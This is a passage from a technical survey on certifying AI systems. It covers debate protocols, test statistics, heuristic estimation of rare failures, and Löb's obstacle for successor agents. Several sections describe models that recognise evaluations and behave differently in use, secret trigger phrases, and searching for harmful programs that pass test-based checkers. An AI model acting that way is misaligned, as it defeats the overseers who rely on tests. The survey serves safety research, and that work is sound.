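The guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't need to know which parts are true, only how they support the conclusion. So he doesn't have to be as capable as Alice, which removes an assumption that Chen and colleagues criticize in earlier forms of debate. But Alice must be able to answer every part correctly.

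Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If each split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the checker together need about ρᵈ questions to the oracle. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this theorem even though its checker asks only one question, because Bob does the searching and his questions count toward the total. The theorem applies to a fixed way of splitting the claim, so Alice might still save questions with a better split. It also models people as a black box. To get around the limit the way IP = PSPACE does, the checker would need something like the source code of human judgment.

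### Back to one prover

In July 2026 Chen and colleagues showed that a single prover is enough for computations that are *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Counting the risky passages isn't robust, because one wrong answer changes the count, but deciding whether most passages are risky is robust unless they are split almost evenly.

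In the simplest version, the prover runs the program, lists every question the program asks the oracle along with the answer, and sends the checker a fingerprint of the list. The prover then gives a succinct argument that the program, given these answers, asks these questions and produces the claimed result. This argument doesn't involve the oracle, because the answers are now fixed data. The checker then picks 2/ε random entries from the list and asks the oracle those questions again. If more than a share ε of the listed answers are wrong, the checker has at most a 14% chance of missing them all. Otherwise, robustness ensures that the result is still right. For ε = 1%, the checker asks 200 questions, however many the program asks.

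One prover is also enough if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes all the questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the checker tests at a single random point whether the answers match the questions. This takes only one query to the oracle, but the query usually doesn't correspond to a meaningful question, so a lawyer acting as the oracle couldn't answer it. If the oracle is a database, its owner could calculate the answer from all the entries.

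The table shows the resources required, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The program takes an input of length n and has a circuit with D layers. It makes ℓ queries in d stages, and the queries in each stage can depend on answers from earlier stages. In the first two rows, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

| Condition | Sound against | Questions to the oracle | Checker's time | Rounds |
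|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions independent of the answers | Any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust | Any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | n | Logarithmic |

With a million questions, 100 layers and ε = 1%, εℓD is a million. The protocols that are sound against any prover therefore spare people many questions but don't save the checker much time.

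An honest prover also has to know the oracle's answers. The checker rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts the lawyer's answers correctly 99% of the time would have only a 13% chance of passing 200 random questions. A practical version would have to allow some mismatches. The checker also needs the program in advance, so the method doesn't yet help with tasks that nobody knows how to write as a procedure.

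### What experiments have tested

The best-known experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which two debaters argue and a judge picks an answer. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, except for passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar task. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models acting as judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive without training them further, for example by generating several arguments and using the one that a model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the right answer was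 easier to defend than the wrong one.

But a debater with the story can quote the sentence that settles the question, which isn't possible with an obfuscated argument. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, programming and logic questions, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate again worked better than a single adviser, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. The debaters in the model experiments were usually equally strong, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when the dishonest side is more capable. Today's models are also far stronger than the ones in these experiments.

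The newer protocols depend heavily on accurate judges. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the final questions in the protocol by Li and colleagues. In 5,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about 50 times and a dishonest one about 55 times, too small a difference to tell them apart. The checker would need on the order of 100,000 debates, or several people to judge each question.

Neither remedy works if people tend to make the same mistake. If lawyers generally overlook a certain trap, an honest Alice who points it out loses, and asking more lawyers confirms the error. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the oracle is wrong about some questions, and the paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as a problem for future work. If the computation is robust, its result is still correct when people are wrong about less than a share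 ε of the program's questions. Otherwise, a debate can certify at most that lawyers would approve the contract, not that it is safe to sign.

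## What can tests and estimates establish when a proof is out of reach?

When there is no proof and no prover to question, a checker can still run a model on a sample of inputs and count the failures. This can certify that failures are rare, up to a stated probability of error, but not that the model never fails.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it will receive in use. If the checker draws n of these inputs at random, the probability that it observes no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for p = 3/n and smaller for any larger p. So a checker that reports "the failure rate is below 3/n" only when all n tests are clean is wrong at most 5% of the time. With 3,000 tests, 3/n is a failure rate of one in a thousand.

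Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion in this way takes three billion tests without a failure. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, 3,000 tests have a three-in-a-million chance of revealing it, so the results will almost certainly look the same as those of a model that never fails. For a model that receives a billion prompts a day, a failure rate just under one in a thousand means almost a million failures a day, compared with about one at a rate of one in a billion.

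The calculation assumes that the tests are independent draws from the inputs the model will receive. A thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than a thousand independent tests. The assumption also fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. If a model fails whenever a prompt contains one particular string of ten random words, its failure rate in ordinary use is practically zero, but anyone who learns the string can make it fail at will.

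The checker must also recognize a failure when it occurs, and the developers must settle on the model before the tests. Suppose they try 20 versions, each of which fails on one input in a thousand. Each version has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The result applies only to the weights the checker tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that language models can pass the standard tests and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking update.

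### A trilemma for checkers that can't look inside

Agarwal treats testing as a case of a general trilemma: a procedure can have any two of the properties sound, complete and *tractable* (running in polynomial time), but not all three. Part of her argument relies on the NP-completeness of checking neural networks. The other part is statistical. A checker that runs in polynomial time can try only finitely many inputs, and she assumes that for any finite set of inputs there are two models that agree on all of them although only one is aligned. The checker gives both models the same verdict, so it either certifies the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

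This proof counts the checker's queries, but by Agarwal's definition the checker receives the model itself. In her main example, the model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the input x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside the interval between these numbers, so a checker whose queries all miss this interval can't tell them apart. But a checker that reads θ only has to compare it with 0.05, so it is sound, complete and fast.

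In this example, even a checker that can't read θ needs only one query. It tries x = 0.05 and certifies the model if the output is 1. This test is sound, and the only aligned model it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal proves that a checker with n queries must sometimes miss a whole interval of aligned models, but her proof moves the boundary of alignment after the checker has chosen its queries. A real checker is given the requirement before it starts.

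Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain if P equaled NP. This is wrong for a checker that has the weights of a ReLU network and a linear requirement to check, because the checker could then determine in polynomial time whether a counterexample exists. Her own experiment also counts against the claim. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units and applied interval bound propagation to a square of inputs. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the square without testing any of the infinitely many inputs in them. It abstained on larger parts, which she attributes to the statistical barrier, but loose bounds explain this just as well.

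Only the first half of the trilemma applies to a checker that reads the weights, and that half assumes P ≠ NP and concerns the worst case. The statistical half applies to an outside auditor who can send prompts to a model but can't inspect it. No feasible number of tests can rule out that the company built a model that fails only on one secret phrase. The auditor can still put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use.

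### Models that recognize a test

Even this limit on the failure rate depends on how the model behaves during tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models that can detect signs of being evaluated. Its theorem assumes that the tests cover finitely many situations, that a model's behavior may depend on such signs, and that two models exist that behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. The two models then produce the same distribution of test results, so no rule can tell them apart from those results better than chance, however often the evaluator repeats the tests.

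The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof works without the second, because two models that ignore all signs of a test are just as hard to tell apart if they differ only in untested situations. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem a conditional limitation, not a universal impossibility.

A model that can recognize tests is a more serious problem for the statistical argument. Random tests don't have to cover every situation, because a model that fails in 1% of real situations also fails in about 1% of tests drawn from them. This no longer holds if the model can tell tests from real situations. In Santos-Grueiro's toy example, an agent crosses a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails, but half of the real ones don't. One agent takes the safe path when there are guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when there aren't. It passes every test,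 and the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 0.3%.

Santos-Grueiro also limits how far behavior in use can differ from behavior in tests. If the model's input gives away I bits of information about whether it is in a test, from 0 (none) to 1 (always obvious), the frequency of any action can differ by at most √(2I). For a failure that never occurs in tests, the inequality behind this result gives a stricter limit of about 2I. If the input gives away a thousandth of a bit, the model could therefore pass every test and still fail in about one real case out of 500. For instance, one real prompt in 500 might mention an event that happened after the tests, and the model might fail on only those. To certify a failure rate of one in a billion, I would have to be less than about half a billionth of a bit.

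Such models are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training on examples to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, comply when the context openly announced an evaluation. The model behaved differently when the context only implied one. The experiment doesn't show how often such behavior arises when nobody intends it.

### Estimating an average without running the network

A checker with access to a network's weights can try to calculate how often the network fails instead of waiting for failures. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has shown that this works for some simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of fully connected networks with random weights and n units in each layer, when the inputs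 are drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). Their algorithms pass a description of the values from layer to layer, much as interval bound propagation does, but with approximate probabilities instead of guaranteed ranges.

The alarm network for a car in its lane can illustrate the two simplest versions. Its units are a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and c = ReLU(a + b − 1). If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the true average of c is 0.167.

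The first-order version keeps the mean of each unit and a single number for the units' average variance. The standard formula for ReLU gives both a and b a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The sum a + b − 1 therefore has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. The method treats a and b as independent, so it adds their variances to get 0.682. It then applies the ReLU formula again, as if the sum were normally distributed, and estimates c as 0.238.

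This is too high because a and b are not independent. One is off whenever the other is on. The second-order version also keeps the *covariance* of each pair of units, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The covariance of x and −x is −1. To estimate the covariance of a and b, the method multiplies this by the probability that each unit is on: −1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The variance of the sum falls to 0.682 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.182, and the estimate for c falls to 0.088. This is too low because the true covariance of a and b is only −0.159.

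The second version is no better than the first here because the network is tiny. In a random network with a large width n, each sum has many small contributions, so its distribution is close to normal. The covariance of two units is typically about 1/√n, and the multiplication is accurate for such small values. More detailed versions also track how three, four or more units vary together. The average squared error of the version of order K shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

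One run of the network takes about n² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a squared error of ε², so sampling takes about n²/ε² multiplications per layer. Wu and colleagues prove that their basic algorithm takes about the same number. A second version, which stores the relations between units more compactly, takes only about n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². For a width of 256 and a squared error of 1/65,536, that is 17 million steps instead of 4.3 billion, ignoring constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

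In experiments at width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less error, and in some cases over 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The gain in actual running time is smaller because the current code spends most of that time on overhead.

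The advantage of analytic estimates over sampling grows for rare events. Wu and colleagues analytically estimated the probability that a unit's value exceeds 3, using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with 5,695 runs usually misses an event much rarer than one in 5,695, so it gives an estimate of zero. The analytic estimate was typically within 30% of the truth for probabilities around one in 570,000.

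These estimates can't certify a particular network, because the guarantee holds on average over random weights and the error for one network can be much larger. The networks developers release have also been trained, so their weights aren't random. The depth has to stay fixed as the width grows, and in the experiments the squared error grew roughly as the number of layers to the power K. The inputs must also follow a known formula, and the prompts people send to a chatbot don't follow one. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, it learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suspect that the method works less well once training makes the weights less random.

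### Independent until shown otherwise

This method comes from a program that Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). The program starts from the way mathematicians often estimate a quantity, by treating its parts as independent unless they know a reason not to. A *heuristic argument* is an estimate of this kind. Further facts can change its conclusion, which can't happen to a valid proof.

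For example, a heuristic argument suggests that the Goldbach program never finds the counterexample it looks for. An even number near 4 × 10¹⁸ can be split into two numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a random number of this size is prime with probability of about 1/43. If the two numbers in each split are prime independently of each other, we should expect around 10¹⁵ splits to consist of two primes, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. This is good reason to believe that the program is safe, although nobody has proved it.

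The presumption of independence can also be wrong. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each condition holds for a quarter of the inputs, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The true share is 1/8, because both conditions depend on x₂. A better heuristic argument accounts for the shared input and corrects the estimate. In an interview with Xu, Filan (2023) describes the hope that formalizing such reasoning will make it possible to define when a network produces an output by an unusual mechanism.

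The Alignment Research Center (ARC) mainly wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior that is too rare to appear in tests, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, but observing the catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. Assuming independence is risky, though, because if one hidden trigger sets off all three conditions, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

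For language models, the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the model's internals outperform simple sampling. ARC then turned to random networks, where it can prove how well its methods work.

### Can an estimate always match sampling?

*Competing with sampling* states a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. An estimator receives a network's weights and an *explanation*, a text that describes the network's structure and is at most about as long as the weights. The conjecture is that each type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation for the weights, is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same running time.

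The estimator must be *mechanistic*, which means that its estimates can't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a function has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a heuristic argument predicts an average output of 0, and the output is 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ unless the explanation provides a reason for the pattern. The full conjecture also requires the estimator to be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply state the answer.

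The argument for the conjecture is that a difference large enough for sampling to detect must have a cause. Suppose a function of 100 bits ignores all but ten of them and happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation can list the ten bits that matter, so the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it can use 50% for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

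An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also conjectures that a second procedure can build the explanation by following the training, in about the same time as the training takes. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the finished weights alone may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that, if two equally long programs behave identically, no polynomial-time procedure can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Analyzing the finished weights of a network scrambled this way could be hopeless in the worst case, but the training history might show the structure before it becomes unreadable.

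A counterexample would be a type of network for which sampling works well, but every mechanistic estimator does worse for some weights, whatever explanation it receives. Nobody can conclusively establish a counterexample yet, because ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic" and could respond by changing which estimators count. The evidence so far comes mainly from random problems, such as random networks and random logical formulas, with partial results for networks in which only the last layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and giving it to an estimator, and says that continued failure to do so would be a huge red flag.

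### Do outrageous coincidences always have a reason?

These plans assume that surprising behavior in a network always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has similarly proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences throughout mathematics happen for a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which give a different output for every input.

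The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros too, so about 1,024 would do so on average. The probability that none would is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones.

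According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checker V that receives a circuit and an explanation. V accepts some explanation of polynomial length for every circuit with the property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits.

V would not be sound, because it could accept explanations for up to 1% of random circuits, even though almost no random circuits have the property. A conjecture that required V to reject every circuit without the property would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists believe is false.

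Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every V misses some circuit with the property or accepts too many random ones. Neyman notes that such a refutation might not exhibit any particular circuit. If NP = coNP, then a suitable V exists, as long as at most 1% of random circuits have the property. An unconditional refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which is a major open problem. A refutation that relies on an unproved assumption, perhaps from cryptography, seems more realistic.

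The conjecture would also be pointless if the property turned out to be common among random circuits. Hilton, another ARC researcher, considers this very unlikely but writes that ARC would then have to abandon the conjecture. If the conjecture is false for a deeper reason, ARC says it may lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write that proving the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviors leave a detectable structure, and that refuting it would show that inscrutable circuits can be common. Both claims go somewhat beyond the conjecture, which says only that explanations exist, not that anyone can find them. Refuting it requires only some unexplained circuits for each verifier V, and these might be extremely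 rare.

They also propose a version for neural networks, in which the coincidence is that no input in a given set produces an output with only negative numbers. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide, deep random networks meet this condition only if the activation function's average over a standard normal distribution is zero. ReLU's average is 0.399, and the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Subtracting 0.399 from ReLU fixes this. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture holds for these networks.

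### Running out of tasks

Evaluators can also run out of suitable tests as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This figure becomes unreliable once a model completes most of the longest tasks available, because few remaining tasks could show where it fails. Passing a small number of long tasks is weak evidence, since a model that completes five out of five could still have a failure rate as high as 45% on similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Adding long tasks is slow, because timing a 16-hour task even once takes a skilled person two working days.

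## Can an agent certify another agent as capable as itself?

Suppose an AI system that manages a company's servers writes a new version of itself, which is trained on more data and plans further ahead. Before handing over control, the old version should certify that the new one will never delete customers' files. It can't do this by working out everything the new version will do, because that would require doing all of the new version's computation, which would make the upgrade pointless.

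People often trust a system whose moves they can't predict. A chess player may not know which move a strong chess program will make next but can be confident it will win, because the player knows how the program selects its moves. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The title refers to the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who argued that nobody can predict in detail what a much smarter mind will do. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of such problems, an agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals without knowing exactly what it will do.

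The agent therefore has to examine its successor's standards instead of its individual actions. For example, if the successor deletes a file only after proving that no customer needs it, the agent might certify that rule and leave each decision to the successor. This approach fails even when both use the same standard of proof.

### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for arithmetic. Most people who use S assume that whatever it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that S itself can prove very little of this:

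If S proves "if S proves p, then p", then S proves p.

Suppose p is Goldbach's conjecture. The claim "if S proves p, then p is true" seems obvious, but by Löb's theorem, S can prove it only if S can prove p. If p is instead "1 = 2", the claim amounts to "S never proves that 1 = 2", so a consistent S can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a statement L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if S proves L, then p", and S can prove this equivalence. The proof assumes that S also proves "if S proves p, then p".

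1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also check that proof, so it proves "S proves L". Together with L, this gives a proof of p.
2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves L, then S proves p".
3. Combining this with the assumption, S proves "if S proves L, then p".
4. The statement in step 3 is equivalent to L, so S proves L. By step 1, S also proves p.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor's proofs

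In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. Suppose agent A acts only when it has a proof in S that the action is safe, and it is considering building B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. A can easily prove that B will only take actions that S proves are safe. To conclude that those actions are safe, A also needs the claim "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" for every action B might take.

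Löb's theorem implies that S proves this claim only for actions that it already proves safe. A would have to find a safety proof for each of B's possible actions, which is the work it wanted to leave to B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. It applies even if B is an exact copy of A, so A can't use this argument to approve its own future decisions.

The obstacle blocks only arguments that depend on the successor's proofs being correct. If all of B's commands pass through a fixed program that can't delete files, A can certify that B deletes no files by examining that program, however B reasons. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor.

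### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

A can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let S₁ be S with the additional axiom that everything S proves is true. An agent that uses S₁ can trust a successor that uses S, but that successor can trust only agents that use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each about the system before it, can therefore approve ten generations. Later versions may be faster, but each can prove less than the one before.

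For requirements such as "never does the forbidden thing X", the weaker axiom that S is consistent is enough. If S proved that a program never does X, but the program did X at step 1,000, then tracing those 1,000 steps would give a proof in S that the program does X, so S would be inconsistent. Agents still use up one axiom per generation, because S can't prove its own consistency.

Another idea is to let every version assume that the next one is reliable. *Embedded Agency* warns that agents which trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound. In the *procrastination paradox*, for example, an agent has to press a button on some day but doesn't mind which. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's version is reliable and will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing today. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

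Limiting the length of proofs removes the obstacle in principle. Suppose B accepts only proofs of up to n characters. There are finitely many texts of up to n characters, so a proof in S can cover them one by one, confirm the conclusion of each valid proof, and so establish that B's short proofs are never wrong. But with 100 symbols there are about 100ⁿ texts, so to construct this proof A would have to do all the proof searching that B could ever do.

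Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they can express self-referential statements. A logic of knowledge, for example, has the axiom "if the agent knows p, then p", and Löb's argument then shows that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The paper presents two logics that avoid this. Any such logic has to give up something that seemed natural, either one of the rules in Löb's proof or the self-referential statement L.

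### Agents that reason with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to agents that assign probabilities instead of looking for proofs. The same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it knows them only to within an arbitrarily small margin. They proved that suitable probabilities exist but gave no procedure for computing them.

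*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which means that each takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays on heads, because a commitment to pay was worth $45 on average before the toss.

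In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a plan for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on how it effectively behaves and not on how it thinks. But a single calculation settles all the decisions, so the agent has no later decision to trust, and this isn't Vingean reflection.

In the other version, the agent makes one decision at a time without knowing its other decisions, so it can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red too, and it would gain from a modification that made it press green both times. To prove that the agent doesn't want to modify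 itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it never gets stuck in this way, which they call a bold and unjustifiable assumption. They then try to replace this assumption with narrower ones.

These theorems concern stability. An agent with harmful goals may also see no reason to change itself, so the original agent's safety needs a separate argument.

### Two programs that certify each other

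Löb's theorem can also help an agent certify another. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considers two programs that can read each other's code and then play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate, each receives 2 points, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, it receives 3 points and the other gets nothing. A program therefore scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its opponent does.

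Suppose two programs are each designed to cooperate exactly when the other does. If each simulates the other to find out, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither finishes. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. These do finish, but they defect if the other program's code differs by even a comment.

Critch's *FairBot* searches all texts of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. For large k, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other. One might expect both searches to fail, because each copy seems to be waiting for evidence that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument.

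To see why, let p(k) be the statement "FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. S can carry out this reasoning for all k at once, so it proves "if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k)", which is the kind of claim that Löb's theorem requires. The original theorem would give a proof of p(k) but no limit on its length, and FairBot would not find a proof longer than k characters.

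Critch therefore proved a version with length limits. Suppose S proves, for all k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided f grows fast enough. How fast f must grow depends on E(n), the length S needs to confirm that a given proof of n characters exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c · log k). Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, so f would only have to grow faster than log k. For FairBot, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than log k.

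The logarithm appears because k appears in the proof only as a written number. Raising the limit from a million to a trillion characters lengthens this number from 7 digits to 13, so the proof barely grows while the space for it grows a millionfold. The theorem doesn't give a minimum for k, since that depends on the details of the proof system.

The two programs don't have to be alike, and neither has to be more powerful than the other. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if their limits are high enough. Each program must also search slightly further when its opponent's code is longer. If E is proportional to n, an extra search that grows a little faster than the length of the opponent's code is enough.

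If S is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. A copy of FairBot altered to defect at the last moment would be a different program, and FairBot would defect against it.

### What these certificates are worth

The search is far too slow to run. With 100 symbols, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters. Two FairBots could save time by first trying a proof built from Critch's argument, but each would still have to check every text before defecting. They would also need a proof about the opponent's code, and nobody knows how to find one for a large neural network.

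FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described an idealized agent, PrudentBot, that defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot.

Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that simulation can work if the programs make random choices. His program cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after 100 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. But the program loses 1% of the time to an opponent that always defects.

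Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell discussed a more basic weakness in 2022. They considered a program that cooperates *unless* it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies with a high enough proof-search limit both defect, even though the program sounds friendlier than FairBot. As before, this follows from the bounded version of Löb's theorem, because if a short proof exists that both defect, both find it and defect.

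So these proofs are correct partly because the programs act on them. FairBot's certificate doesn't reveal a disposition to cooperate that would exist without the check. The method can coordinate agents whose behavior depends on each other's verdicts, but it doesn't help certify, for example, that a program never leaks a password, unless the leak depends on such a verdict.

### When the agent can compute the verdict first

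An agent with more computing power than its checker may be able to run the checker and learn the verdict in advance. The problem *Agent Simulates Predictor*, usually credited to Gary Drescher, shows that this can harm the agent.

The checker reads the agent's code and then prepares two boxes. Box A always contains $1,000. Box B contains a million dollars if the checker has certified that the agent will take only box B, and is empty otherwise. The checker has too little time to run the agent, but the agent has enough time to run the checker.

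Suppose the agent computes the verdict and then takes whatever pays best. It takes both boxes either way, because doing so gives it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if box B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if box B is empty. The checker can determine this from the code without running it, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A one-line program, "take only box B", would get $1,000,000.

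Here the checker is right, whereas the earlier program makes the checker wrong by querying it and doing the opposite. The agent loses because it responds to the verdict. A company might similarly refuse an AI system access to its accounts if the code shows that the system would take money once it had access. The system would do better, and be easier to certify, if its behavior didn't depend on the verdict.

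An updateless agent should ideally choose its whole policy before it computes the checker's verdict, but it is hard to decide when to stop thinking and commit. If the agent commits too early, it may overlook something important, and if it thinks for too long, it works out the verdict and then has a reason to take both boxes. No generally accepted decision theory specifies how long the agent should think.

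A sound checker remains sound even if the agent knows the verdict in advance. If an AI system tries thousands of programs on a copy of the checker before submitting one, every program that passes will still have the required property. With a checker that relies on tests, the system can use the same search to find a harmful program that passes.

### Does the checker have to be as complex as the agent?

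In 2006 Shane Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every binary sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant. The predictor guesses each digit from the ones before it, and it *learns* the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Complexity is again the length of the shortest program, here one that prints the sequence or computes the predictor's guesses.

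The proof uses a program that runs a given predictor at every step and prints the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is always wrong about the resulting sequence. The program is the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 10,000 bits must therefore fail on some sequence whose complexity is not much more than 10,000 bits. This limit is nearly exact, because a predictor with a complexity of n bits plus a multiple of log n can learn to predict all sequences with a complexity of up to n bits.

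Combined with Chaitin's theorem, this also limits what a formal system can prove about predictors. If the system could prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to some very large n, it could also prove that the predictor itself has high complexity, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof. Very general predictors exist, but beyond a certain level of generality, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor is that general.

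A checker can be less complex than the agent it checks. Legg's predictor is given only past outputs, but a checker that receives the agent's code can use a short interpreter to predict any deterministic program, however complex, by running it. This takes time but doesn't require a more complex checker. A checker also usually needs to establish only one property of one agent, which can be easy even if the agent is enormous.

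### Probabilities for computations that haven't finished

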